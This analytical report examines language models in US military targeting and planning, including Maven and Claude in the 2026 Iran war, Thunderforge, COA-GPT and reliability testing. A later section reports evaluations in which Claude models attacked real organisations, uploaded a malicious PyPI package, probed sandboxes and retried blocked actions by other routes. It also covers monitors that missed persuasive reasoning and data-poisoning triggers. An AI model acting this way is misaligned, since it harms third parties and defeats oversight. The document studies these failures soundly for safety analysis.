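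The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The average was one target every 86 seconds, but nobody had to find, examine and approve each target in that time, since many people work in parallel and planning had begun before the first day. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven proposed hundreds of targets before the attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House total as more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The first day was about three times as busy as that average, as one would expect if staff had prepared many targets in advance. The count of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, or how much of the increase came from Claude rather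 than from the older software or from having more aircraft and missiles in the region.

Only one of the published figures is specifically about language models. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting would be fifty times faster than before. CSIS repeats the claim without describing a test behind it, and the NGA was not a neutral judge because it produced Maven's vision models. The claim may still be right for some tasks, such as reading reports and drafting summaries.

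Even if software really did prepare targets fifty times faster, the whole process would speed up by less, because staff would still have to review the material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff need ten hours to assemble the material on a target and one hour to review it. If software assembles it in twelve minutes and the review still takes an hour, the total falls from eleven hours to an hour and twelve minutes, about nine times faster. Review then takes up 83 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent, so any large further gain would have to come from shortening the review.

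### Did Claude propose targets?

Several news organisations reported in March 2026 that US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, and the evidence for this is strong. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources familiar with the military's use of AI. Later that month, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) described Anthropic's products as in use in the Iran operations and reported on plans by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to replace them. US forces had also reportedly used Claude earlier in 2026 in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. CSIS says they used it through a Palantir system but does not specify which one, so it is unclear whether it was Maven.

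Accounts conflict on what Claude did. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of Claude's uses, which includes "target identification", intelligence assessments and simulated battles. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them, but gives no source. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Defense One (2026) also objects to calling Central Command's software "Claude-based", because the chatbot is only one part of Maven.

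Some of the disagreement may come from the word "Maven". If a vision model marks a missile launcher, an analyst confirms it, and Claude writes the summary, a person could truthfully say that Maven suggested the target and Claude did not. The *Post*'s sentence describes the two together. The *Journal*'s phrase is harder to reconcile, though "target identification" could mean helping an analyst work out what a known building is for. All the sources may also have had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic would not want the public to blame its model for a bombing, and officials who like the software may give its newest part more credit than it deserves.

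In March 2026 MIT Technology Review published an unnamed US defence official's example of how a generative model might be used in targeting. Staff would give the model a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, taking account of factors such as where aircraft were. People would then check the result. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* presents this example as something the military was doing in Iran. That may be true, but the official described only what could happen. Even if US forces did use a model this way in Iran, the source close to Anthropic could still be right, because the model would be ranking a list it had not drawn up.

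The public evidence supports the claim that Claude searched, summarised and analysed material that staff used in planning strikes. It makes it plausible that Claude also ranked targets, but doesn't establish that Claude proposed any target that no person or other program had already found. CBS News noted that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model, and NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that senior members of the committee that oversees the armed forces also lacked a clear understanding of how AI was being used.

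Whether software proposes targets or ranks them matters less to the outcome than the people arguing over the difference suggest. The software in the port case ranked sixty buildings. If the force has bombs for ten, and staff work down the list from the top, the ranking determines which ten the commander considers. This is true whether a language model, another program or a junior officer proposed the sixty. A summary can also affect whether a single building is chosen if it leaves out the only report that mentions children.

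### Israeli, Ukrainian, Chinese and NATO systems

The best-known Israeli systems seem to rely on older kinds of machine learning. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported in 2023 and 2024 that the Gospel recommended buildings to attack, while Lavender scored individuals by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. Responsible Statecraft gives Lavender's false-positive rate as 10 per cent and says that Israeli forces largely ignored it. Staff can calculate such a rate because Lavender gives the same kind of answer about every person, so they can check a sample of names and count the mistakes. A tool that answers whatever question an analyst types has no single error rate. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Israeli military intelligence was also building a language model from intercepted Palestinian communications, to search them and answer questions about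 them, which is closer to what Claude did in Maven.

Ukraine's Delta resembles the older parts of Maven. It puts drone video and reports from many sources on a shared map, and public descriptions of its AI mostly concern recognising vehicles and equipment in video. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that China is experimenting with decision-support systems at the strategic and tactical levels. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a language model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, to process intelligence and answer questions. Such research is not evidence that Chinese commanders use the model to plan strikes.

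NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 and listed language models among the system's tools. Several of its members already had some experience with the software from a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

### The models in Maven at the end of 2026

The Pentagon decided in early 2026 to remove Claude from its systems after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use. The Marine Corps stopped using Claude in Maven almost at once, according to a Marine colonel quoted in March in Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Other commands kept Claude longer. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

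The clearest official statement came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". According to Michael, Maven's users much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He wanted the military to use several models so that it would not depend on one company again. In October the BBC reported that the whole department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (also published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

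As of December 2026, officials have publicly identified only OpenAI's and xAI's models as being in Maven. They have not said which versions, or which model handles which task. Google also has an agreement to supply classified networks, but Michael mentioned only ChatGPT and Grok when describing what Maven's users had tried.

Changing the model in Maven affects many people. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. Kahn is more worried about the users, who learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second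 look. They may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Until they learn the new model's faults, Kahn expects a somewhat higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

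## What language-model agents do in operational planning

Operational planning produces a plan that tells many units where to be, and with what, over days or weeks, whereas a strike is over in minutes and staff can often see soon afterwards what it hit. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* describes staff officers working from readiness reports, transport timetables, the loads that bridges and ports can take, and stocks of supplies such as ammunition and spare parts. Much of this data sits in ageing computer systems that don't work together, so officers spend hundreds of hours collecting it before they can work out the best course of action.

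Mistakes in a plan can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose the headquarters in the port case has to land 480 vehicles and get them to an inland town by the tenth day. The plan relies on a bridge that 20 vehicles can cross in an hour, so the column needs one day to cross. A person or a program accepted that line of data in the first hour of planning, but it predates a flood, and on the sixth day engineers find that the bridge can no longer carry lorries. The only ferry takes four vehicles an hour, so the crossing now takes five days. The fuel arrives after the infantry, and the commander has to halt or attack short of supplies.

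Thunderforge is a Pentagon project to give much of this work to language-model agents. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded the prototype contract to the AI company Scale AI. Microsoft supplies language models, and the defence company Anduril supplies Lattice, its software for combining sensor data. The first customers are the US military headquarters for the Pacific and Europe. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that summarises planning material, drafts plans and orders, plays out courses of action in automated wargames, and compares their advantages and risks. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a design in which several agents each act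 as a digital staff officer and combine their analyses for the planners.

### From the commander's intent to the orders

Goecks and Waytowich's *COA-GPT* (2024) gives the full instructions for a much smaller system that they built at the US Army's research laboratory using GPT-4 Turbo, a model far weaker than today's. The system starts from the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation should achieve. In their test, the intent was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the corner of the map. The prompt also gave the position of each bridge and listed every unit on both sides.

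The model also needs background knowledge. Goecks and Waytowich pasted in five sentences of doctrine that list the standard forms of attack and defence. Larger systems search for their material. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a library for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. Thunderforge's designers intend it to query military databases. In the bridge example, the search might return the old survey because it closely matches the question, and miss an engineer's message about flood damage.

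The model then drafts courses of action. COA-GPT's instructions require each one to be feasible, acceptable in cost and risk, suited to the mission and clearly different from the others. The model must also explain why its plan meets these standards, so the commander receives the plan together with an argument for it. It must order every friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Neither command tells a unit to wait, an option also missing from the port case. In the instructions' sample plan, the order for an aviation unit carries an infantry unit's identification number. This error may have done no harm, but a commander who read only the finished plans would have no reason to notice it.

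The model produces a draft in seconds. The planner sees a map with arrows and a short summary, types in changes and gets a new version. In the test, the model followed two such requests. The first was for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send the scout unit alone to one bridge and split the ground force between two enemy artillery positions.

COA-GPT simulates a plan only after the commander has approved it. Goecks and Waytowich ran the simulations in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units facing 17 enemy ones. The best version of COA-GPT scored on average 3.4 per cent below a human expert. Even without human feedback, the plans it wrote from text alone scored higher on average than the earlier AI systems, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. But COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other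 methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because each unit kept its first order to the end, while the expert and the earlier systems could give new orders during the battle.

The rule used to score COA-GPT's plans may matter more than the scores they received. A plan earned ten points for each enemy unit destroyed, lost ten for each friendly unit lost, and earned further points for crossing bridges. The score has no term for civilians. All else being equal, a plan that destroys 14 enemy units and loses ten friendly ones gets the same score as a plan that destroys eight and loses four. COA-GPT reports casualties separately, so a commander could see the difference, but a program that sorted plans by score alone would hide it.

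The enemy in the game followed a script in which ground units held fixed positions and aircraft flew a fixed patrol, so the test couldn't show how the plans would do against an opponent who reacted. Language models can play such an opponent or judge the results. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes models that search doctrine and then decide the outcomes of simulated battles within the rules of that doctrine, and reports that AI in Air Force exercises cut this judging from hours to minutes. *From Strategy to Code* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) reports that NATO tried language models across the main jobs in a wargame in November 2025. A model that plays the enemy may not behave as the real enemy would, and in some simulated crises models have escalated conflicts unpredictably.

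After the simulation, staff compare the courses of action, revise the one they prefer and turn it into orders. COA-GPT's plans went into the game as commands that the game could run directly. Thunderforge is supposed to draft orders for staff to review. Bryce Goodman, who led the project for the Defense Innovation Unit, warned that a model could present a convincing plan that turns out to send a warship through Australia. Anyone who plots the route would catch that error, but a plan that relies on a flooded bridge is harder to catch because it makes sense apart from that one fact.

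### The 72-hour air plan

Much of planning is scheduling, which doesn't need a language model. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco show this in a case study of the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process in which US forces plan each day's flights. Staff spend the first 12 hours on the commander's guidance and then about a day on the target list, which they lock 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Meanwhile they choose weapons and match them with aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers. The final document, the air tasking order, lists each aircraft's target, radio frequencies, refuelling times and other details.

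A cycle may involve hundreds of targets, and one late addition can disrupt the whole schedule. An aircraft sent to the new target can no longer strike its original one, and its tanker and escort may have to move too. One of the two researchers saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly become frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets that staff had already prepared.

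Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that software should match aircraft to missions much as FedEx and Amazon schedule deliveries. The program would produce a schedule in minutes, and with human review the step might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. When a new target arrived, the program would work out the resulting changes and offer planners options. People would still choose the weapons for each target, because the researchers doubt that software could do this reliably. They would limit language models to narrow jobs, such as writing the instructions that aircrew read and preparing versions that allies may see, where they expect the models to invent fewer facts.

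Planners can check whether a schedule sends one tanker to two places at once more easily than they can check a paragraph about what the enemy intends. Shared data could also prevent some deaths. Staff now keep separate spreadsheets and slides, so one headquarters may move a building to the no-strike list while another works from an old copy that still shows it as a target. But automation bias may lead officers to stop cross-checking the data, and leaders may cut the time and staff for judgement because the other steps have become so fast.

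The proposed tools do not exist, although software companies already sell programs that can schedule on this scale. The main obstacle is that much of the data sits in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep.

### In use, on trial or only announced

The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. According to a Pentagon statement of 1 May 2026, summarised in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), more than 1.3 million personnel had used it in its first five months, and hundreds of thousands of agents had been deployed. The statement doesn't show how many of these agents help with war plans, and most of them probably do office work. But a planner could build an agent to collect bridge data as easily as one to sort email. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence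 security official said that staff had many opportunities to build their own agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Indo-Pacific Command has used a language model at its headquarters since at least February 2025, when its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, said that it was helping commanders make decisions (Defense One, *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*, 2025). The command first received Thunderforge as a trial. Staff planned to use it in the second half of the 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, where they fight a simulated enemy. The exercise helps certify the command's forces as ready for combat. According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), Thunderforge was to run simulations and assess courses of action. IEEE Spectrum later reported that the command had tested some of the functions in a tabletop exercise in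 June 2025.

By October 2026 both commands were using Thunderforge to help with planning, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, in an item promoting a Scale AI booklet. The digest reports that an unnamed defence research organisation found planning teams 36 per cent faster at mission analysis, the early step in which staff work out what their orders require, with results at least as good as control groups'. The advertisement for the booklet, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the same figure to planning time as a whole. As with targeting, speeding up one step shortens the whole process by a smaller percentage. Neither source describes a real operation that staff planned with Thunderforge.

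The Air Force has tried similar tools. In its Capstone 2025 experiment, staff re-planned missions using programs that generate courses of action, according to the Air Force's own account (AFLCMC, *Capstone 2025*). The organisers made the scenario harder with bad weather, closed air bases and weapons shortages (DefenseScoop, 2025). Other tools reached people supporting the war with Iran. Technical experts built dozens of prototype apps, some of them AI bots, beside staff at Transportation Command, which moves US forces and their supplies (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

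The most ambitious programme is Agent Network, whose scope the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy describes as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched it on 25 June with Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as contractors. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, and says the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously. The release announces a launch but describes the testing and most of the benefits in the future tense, so it is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants than of what commanders already have.

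### Choices that nobody reviews

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) expects agents to make the first pass at interpreting events and proposing responses, while people set the intent, apply judgement and "own the risk". It also says such systems "deliver every option". No commander could read every option, so the software has to select some. The commander judges only the courses of action that appear on the screen (the option set).

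The Cipher Brief argues that planning software should log why it chose one course of action over another. Engineers settle some of these choices in advance for every plan, and the model or the software around it makes others afresh each time. Without a log, and somebody with time to read it, probably nobody at the headquarters will review the following:

- Which records to use. The system may find two reports on the bridge and build the plan on the older one.
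- What to assume where the records are silent. If nobody has timed how long the port takes to unload a ship, the model still needs a figure for the schedule. It may supply one without marking it as a guess, and later steps will treat the guess as a fact.
- How to turn the intent into a score. "Keep damage to the town low" could become a limit on the number of bombs, or it could drop out because no program in the system measures it.
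- Which drafts to drop. Agents might write twelve courses of action and show three, having removed the rest because they scored badly or looked too much like another draft. A second run might produce a different twelve. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason.
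- How the simulated enemy fights, and whether to rank plans by their average result or their worst one. A plan that usually wins easily but sometimes loses half the force could come first on one ranking and last on the other.
- What else changes in a revision. A planner who asks for one unit to move gets a whole new plan, and may look only at that unit.
- What the summary leaves out. The full plan may say that everything depends on one bridge, while the half-page that the commander reads says only that the route is open.
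- How to fill in the orders. A commander who approves "secure the town by the tenth day" has not chosen the roads, the timings or what a unit should do if civilians are using the same road, and the software may write all of these into the orders.

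## Whether a general-purpose model has a bounded operating envelope

A commander can get a figure for how often a radar-seeking munition dives on the wrong transmitter. The commander might also want to know how often a language model leaves out something important when it lists three courses of action. To measure that, testers would need to know what the model's job is, under what conditions it does that job, and what counts as an error.

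Schraagen states the bounded-envelope premise in *Bounded Autonomy*, where he holds that autonomous weapons exist only in a bounded form because people set the tasks, conditions and constraints in advance. He thinks commanders would reject a weapon that rewrote its own rules, because they could not predict what it would do.

But Schraagen also allows AI to help develop the plan, which the commander adjusts or approves before it goes to the weapon. The plan sets the tasks, conditions and constraints. If a language model drafts it, the model has helped set the limits meant to make the weapon controllable, so it matters whether the model has an operating envelope of its own.

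### Task and conditions

Simpson and Müller write that the tolerance level (the degree of reliability a system has to meet) is "defined for each task". The munition's task can be stated in one line: dive on a target that matches a given signature, inside a given area, within thirty minutes.

A general-purpose model accepts any text, so the user sets the task with each prompt. An analyst can ask which buildings lorries visited at night, then ask what a man's phone records suggest about his loyalties, and get a fluent answer to both. Testers may have covered only the first question. A sign warns truck drivers of a bridge's weight limit, but the analyst's screen may show no warning that the second question is untested.

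The operating conditions are just as hard to specify. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that even a rifle has no single reliability score. How often it jams depends on whether someone fires it in a laboratory, a forest, a swamp or a sandy desert, and on whether they know to clear out the sand. The article recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a given task when a given person uses it. For a language model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt, the documents a search retrieves, the length of the conversation and the version of the model. The user also matters more than with a rifle, because the wording of a prompt affects which task the model performs as well as how well it performs it.

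The enemy may control some of a model's operating conditions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the many kinds of military software called AI, cites research in which 250 poisoned items in the training data were enough to compromise a model. Poisoned items can plant a trigger, such as a phrase, that makes the model misbehave only when it appears. Testers who draw their prompts from ordinary work would almost certainly never include the trigger, so the model could pass any number of trials and still fail when the enemy used it.

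### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a force nevertheless settles on one task, such as listing the buildings in a district that meet set criteria, and specifies the conditions and what counts as a failure. It wants to show that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Testers run the task *n* times and see no failures.

A run of trials without a failure doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, since a model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without a mistake. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that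 have not yet occurred* takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise think a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Setting 3/*n* equal to 1/1,000 gives 3,000 trials without a failure. A hundred such trials rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. If one failure occurs, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same conclusion, and if two occur, they need about 6,300. Even a model that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

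Those trials cover one kind of task. Testing ten kinds would take 30,000 trials, or about 53,000 if the force wants to be 95 per cent sure of all ten together. The force would have to start the trials again for each new version of the model, because the earlier ones tested a different system. The Pentagon replaced the model in Maven in 2026 and wants to use several companies' models in future, each of which would need its own trials.

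A computer can run 30,000 prompts quickly, but somebody has to mark the answers. If an experienced targeting officer needs half an hour for each one, the marking takes 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Another model could mark them faster, but its mistakes would affect the result. If it detects only half the failures, *n* trials with no detected failures show that the failure rate is below 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

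It is also easy to write test prompts that are not independent. Testers short of material may write thirty scenarios and reword each a hundred times. If the model gets either every version of a scenario right or every version wrong, the 3,000 prompts count as only thirty trials, and passing them all rules out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

The standard of 1 error in 1,000 is arbitrary, and a less strict one may be enough for work that people check. The tolerable error rate depends on the harm an error would do. Wood and colleagues point out that a program for processing intelligence and one for nominating targets can make the same mistake with very different consequences. A force might accept one bad summary in 50, and showing that a model meets that standard takes only about 150 trials without an error. But in a system like Maven, the same summary may later support a strike,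 so the people who set the standard have to know how the summary will be used.

### When a ranking or a plan counts as a failure

The munition's trials were easy to score because it either locked on to a civilian radar or didn't, but a ranking is harder to score. In the port case, suppose the force has bombs for ten of the sixty buildings. Testers could count a failure whenever a building without rockets reaches the top ten. After a strike, staff may be able to check the ten buildings they hit, but they may never learn what was in the other fifty. A building full of rockets that the software ranked fifty-fifth would not appear in the records as a mistake. The organisers of an exercise know where the rockets are only because they put them there.

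Some small errors in a ranking of targets matter more than others. If the force strikes the top ten buildings, swapping the ninth and tenth makes little difference, but swapping the tenth and eleventh changes whose neighbours are in danger. Other faults would show up only across many rankings. For example, the software might regularly rank buildings in crowded districts too high because more phones there produce more intercepted calls.

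The quality of plans is also hard to test. At the port, the software was right about the rockets and offered three workable options, but it failed to include waiting. Testers can count missing options only if someone has written down what a good list would contain, and experts would not all write the same list. If two experienced planners disagree about one plan in ten, their verdicts can't establish a failure rate of one in 1,000, however many plans they mark. Results in the field don't reliably show whether a plan was good either, since a poor plan may succeed against a weak enemy.

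Wood and colleagues warn that a language model may replace a legal term with one that means much the same in ordinary English but something different in law. For example, the treaty definition of a military objective requires, among other things, an "effective contribution to military action". Describing a building as "useful to the enemy" seems like a fair paraphrase, but the phrase is broader and could include a bakery.

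Testers can still count simpler errors, such as a target on the no-strike list, a reference to a record that doesn't exist, or a ship's route that crosses land. A force should count them, but the port plan could have passed all these checks.

### Agents in a simulation that was not one

A force might try to make up for the missing envelope by instructing the model which data to use, which systems to leave alone and when to stop. Tests in 2026 gave some evidence of how reliably models follow such instructions.

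In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, where a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

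Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model's written reasoning correctly identified the company as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the network. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the network was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

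These incidents are weak evidence that models ignore limits, because the prompts didn't set any. "No internet access" was a false description of the network, and no prompt said which systems were out of bounds. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Anthropic's follow-up tests are more informative because the exercise, run on a simulated internet, had a stated scope and the only solution lay outside it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Rates in real use may be lower, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models reasoned, correctly this time, that the setting was fake.

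The results also support testing each version on each kind of task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did about equally badly in the hacking exercise. But in software-engineering tasks that they could not finish without probing the boundary of their sandbox (the closed-off space in which they ran), Opus 5 tried to cross it in 15 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Newer versions were not always safer. In the hacking exercise, Opus 4.8 did severe harm in 39 per cent of runs, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.7.

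Ordinary testing could easily have missed all this, and Anthropic says that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found break-ins in six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have an 88 per cent chance of finding none. Yet when Anthropic deliberately recreated the awkward conditions, one model took harmful actions in most of its runs. An average over routine conditions therefore reveals little about the unusual conditions in which a model fails regularly, and an enemy has good reason to look for those.

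Another developer's model behaved similarly in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people and organisations during a cyber exercise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online, so the case is poor evidence of whether models obey stated limits.

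None of these tests involved planning strikes, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for a military agent, because it could be ordered to find a way through an enemy's air defences.

Simpson and Müller suggest that their blameworthiness gap applies to machines whose goals the programmers have fixed, though their argument doesn't depend on this. By that test, the Claude models were still tools, because Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercises they were given. The incidents therefore don't show the kind of independence that worried Sparrow. But the models chose how to pursue the goals they were given, which shows that fixing an agent's goal leaves most of its operating envelope open.

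### Drawing the envelope around the workflow

A defender of the no-gap view can accept all this and reply that armed forces field a workflow, not a bare model. In that workflow, particular people use particular software on particular data and need approval for particular steps. The workflow can have definite limits even if the model has none. Anthropic's incidents support this reply, since the company believes none of them would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. Removing the connection keeps a model offline whether or not it would follow an instruction to stay offline.

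*Stop Saying "AI"* makes the related argument that critics should name particular systems and say what is wrong with each. One of its examples is GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that uses a language model to search the department's policies, which are more than a hundred times as long as *War and Peace*. It mainly finds documents and writes little text, so users can read the policy itself. Wood and colleagues think it meets a real need without raising many concerns. Its failures are also fairly easy to count, because testers can collect questions for which experts already know the governing policy and check how often the search finds it.

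The headquarters in the port case could have used a similar design, in which the model would only turn an analyst's question into one of twelve fixed database searches. The program would show which search it ran and list the matching records by number. Each building's folder would have a field for the latest check for residents, which only the database could fill, and the program wouldn't forward a folder while that field was empty. The commander's form would always include waiting as an option. The model could still pick the wrong search, and testers could count how often it did, but it couldn't invent a record, skip the check for residents or remove the option to wait.

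Human checks can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the model picks the wrong search no more than once in 100 times, and analysts catch at least nine in ten of those errors. Then an error goes uncaught no more than once in 1,000 times. About 300 trials without an error would support the first figure, and catching all of about 30 planted errors would support the second. That is far less work than 3,000 trials, though confidence in the combined result is a little lower.

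The saving disappears if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, and real errors may come with a persuasive explanation. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 incident, the program flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. After researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the inputs, actions and results, the program flagged about half. The model's reasoning may sway people less than it swayed the program, but it would be sensible to show an approver the records before the model's argument about them.

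Defenders should be as precise as they ask critics to be. Wood and colleagues mention in a footnote that a system which is not a language model may contain one. Maven is such a mixture, so calling it reliable is as vague as complaining about "AI". Reliability also depends on where the workflow runs. Simpson and Müller observe that regulators license drugs by type, so that one approval covers every pill, but approve large bridges one at a time. Workflows are more like bridges, because a headquarters that copies another's template and connects it to its own out-of-date records has built an untested system.

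### Open prompts and agents

A workflow can give a general-purpose model a bounded operating envelope when software enforces the limits, the task is the same kind each time, and staff can check the output against something other than the model's own account. Open-ended prompting can remove all three conditions. Ask Sage, which Wood and colleagues discuss alongside GAMECHANGER, lets US government employees ask questions or submit tasks in conversation, and uses agents to carry out the tasks. They judge that some of the problems with tools of this kind are insurmountable. Similarly, if an officer uses Maven Logic to build a tool for comparing evacuation routes, the officer has created a new workflow that has not been through trials.

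An adjacent chat window can undermine even a good template. An analyst who finds the residents field empty might ask the model whether anyone lives in the building, read "no sign of residents", and ask a colleague to enter that in the database. The folder would then go forward with an answer that no one had checked. To prevent this, the force could remove the chat window from that stage, or require staff to treat its answers as unconfirmed tips.

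Errors can accumulate when an agent works through many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an uncorrected error, about one plan in 50 will contain a mistake. Reducing that to one plan in 1,000 would require each step to fail only once in 20,000 times, which would take 60,000 error-free trials to show. Testers could run the complete job 3,000 times instead, but the result would apply to later jobs only if they were similar, and people use agents largely for jobs whose steps they can't specify in advance. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic is now adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of turns and tasks that are impossible as set.

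Software can restrain agents too, but its effectiveness varies. Anthropic checked how a program it supplies to customers, which blocks dangerous actions one by one, would have performed in three of the incidents. It would have stopped 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of an unreleased research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked so much like a normal exercise. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, though the program usually blocked that as well.

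A stricter arrangement limits what the agent can access. If it can read only three databases and write only to a folder of drafts, its error rate is still unknown, but the drafts can do no harm until a person uses them, and staff can first check them as they would a stranger's work. An agent that can search every system in a headquarters and send orders to units has an unknown error rate and no such limits.

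## How language models behave when tested on military decisions

Maven runs on classified networks, where outside researchers can't test it. They test ordinary commercial models instead, usually by putting a model in charge of an imaginary country and recording what it does in a crisis. This is quite different from drafting options for a military staff, but these simulations are among the few public sources on how language models choose between military actions.

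Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play eight imaginary nations for 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the design. The other study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

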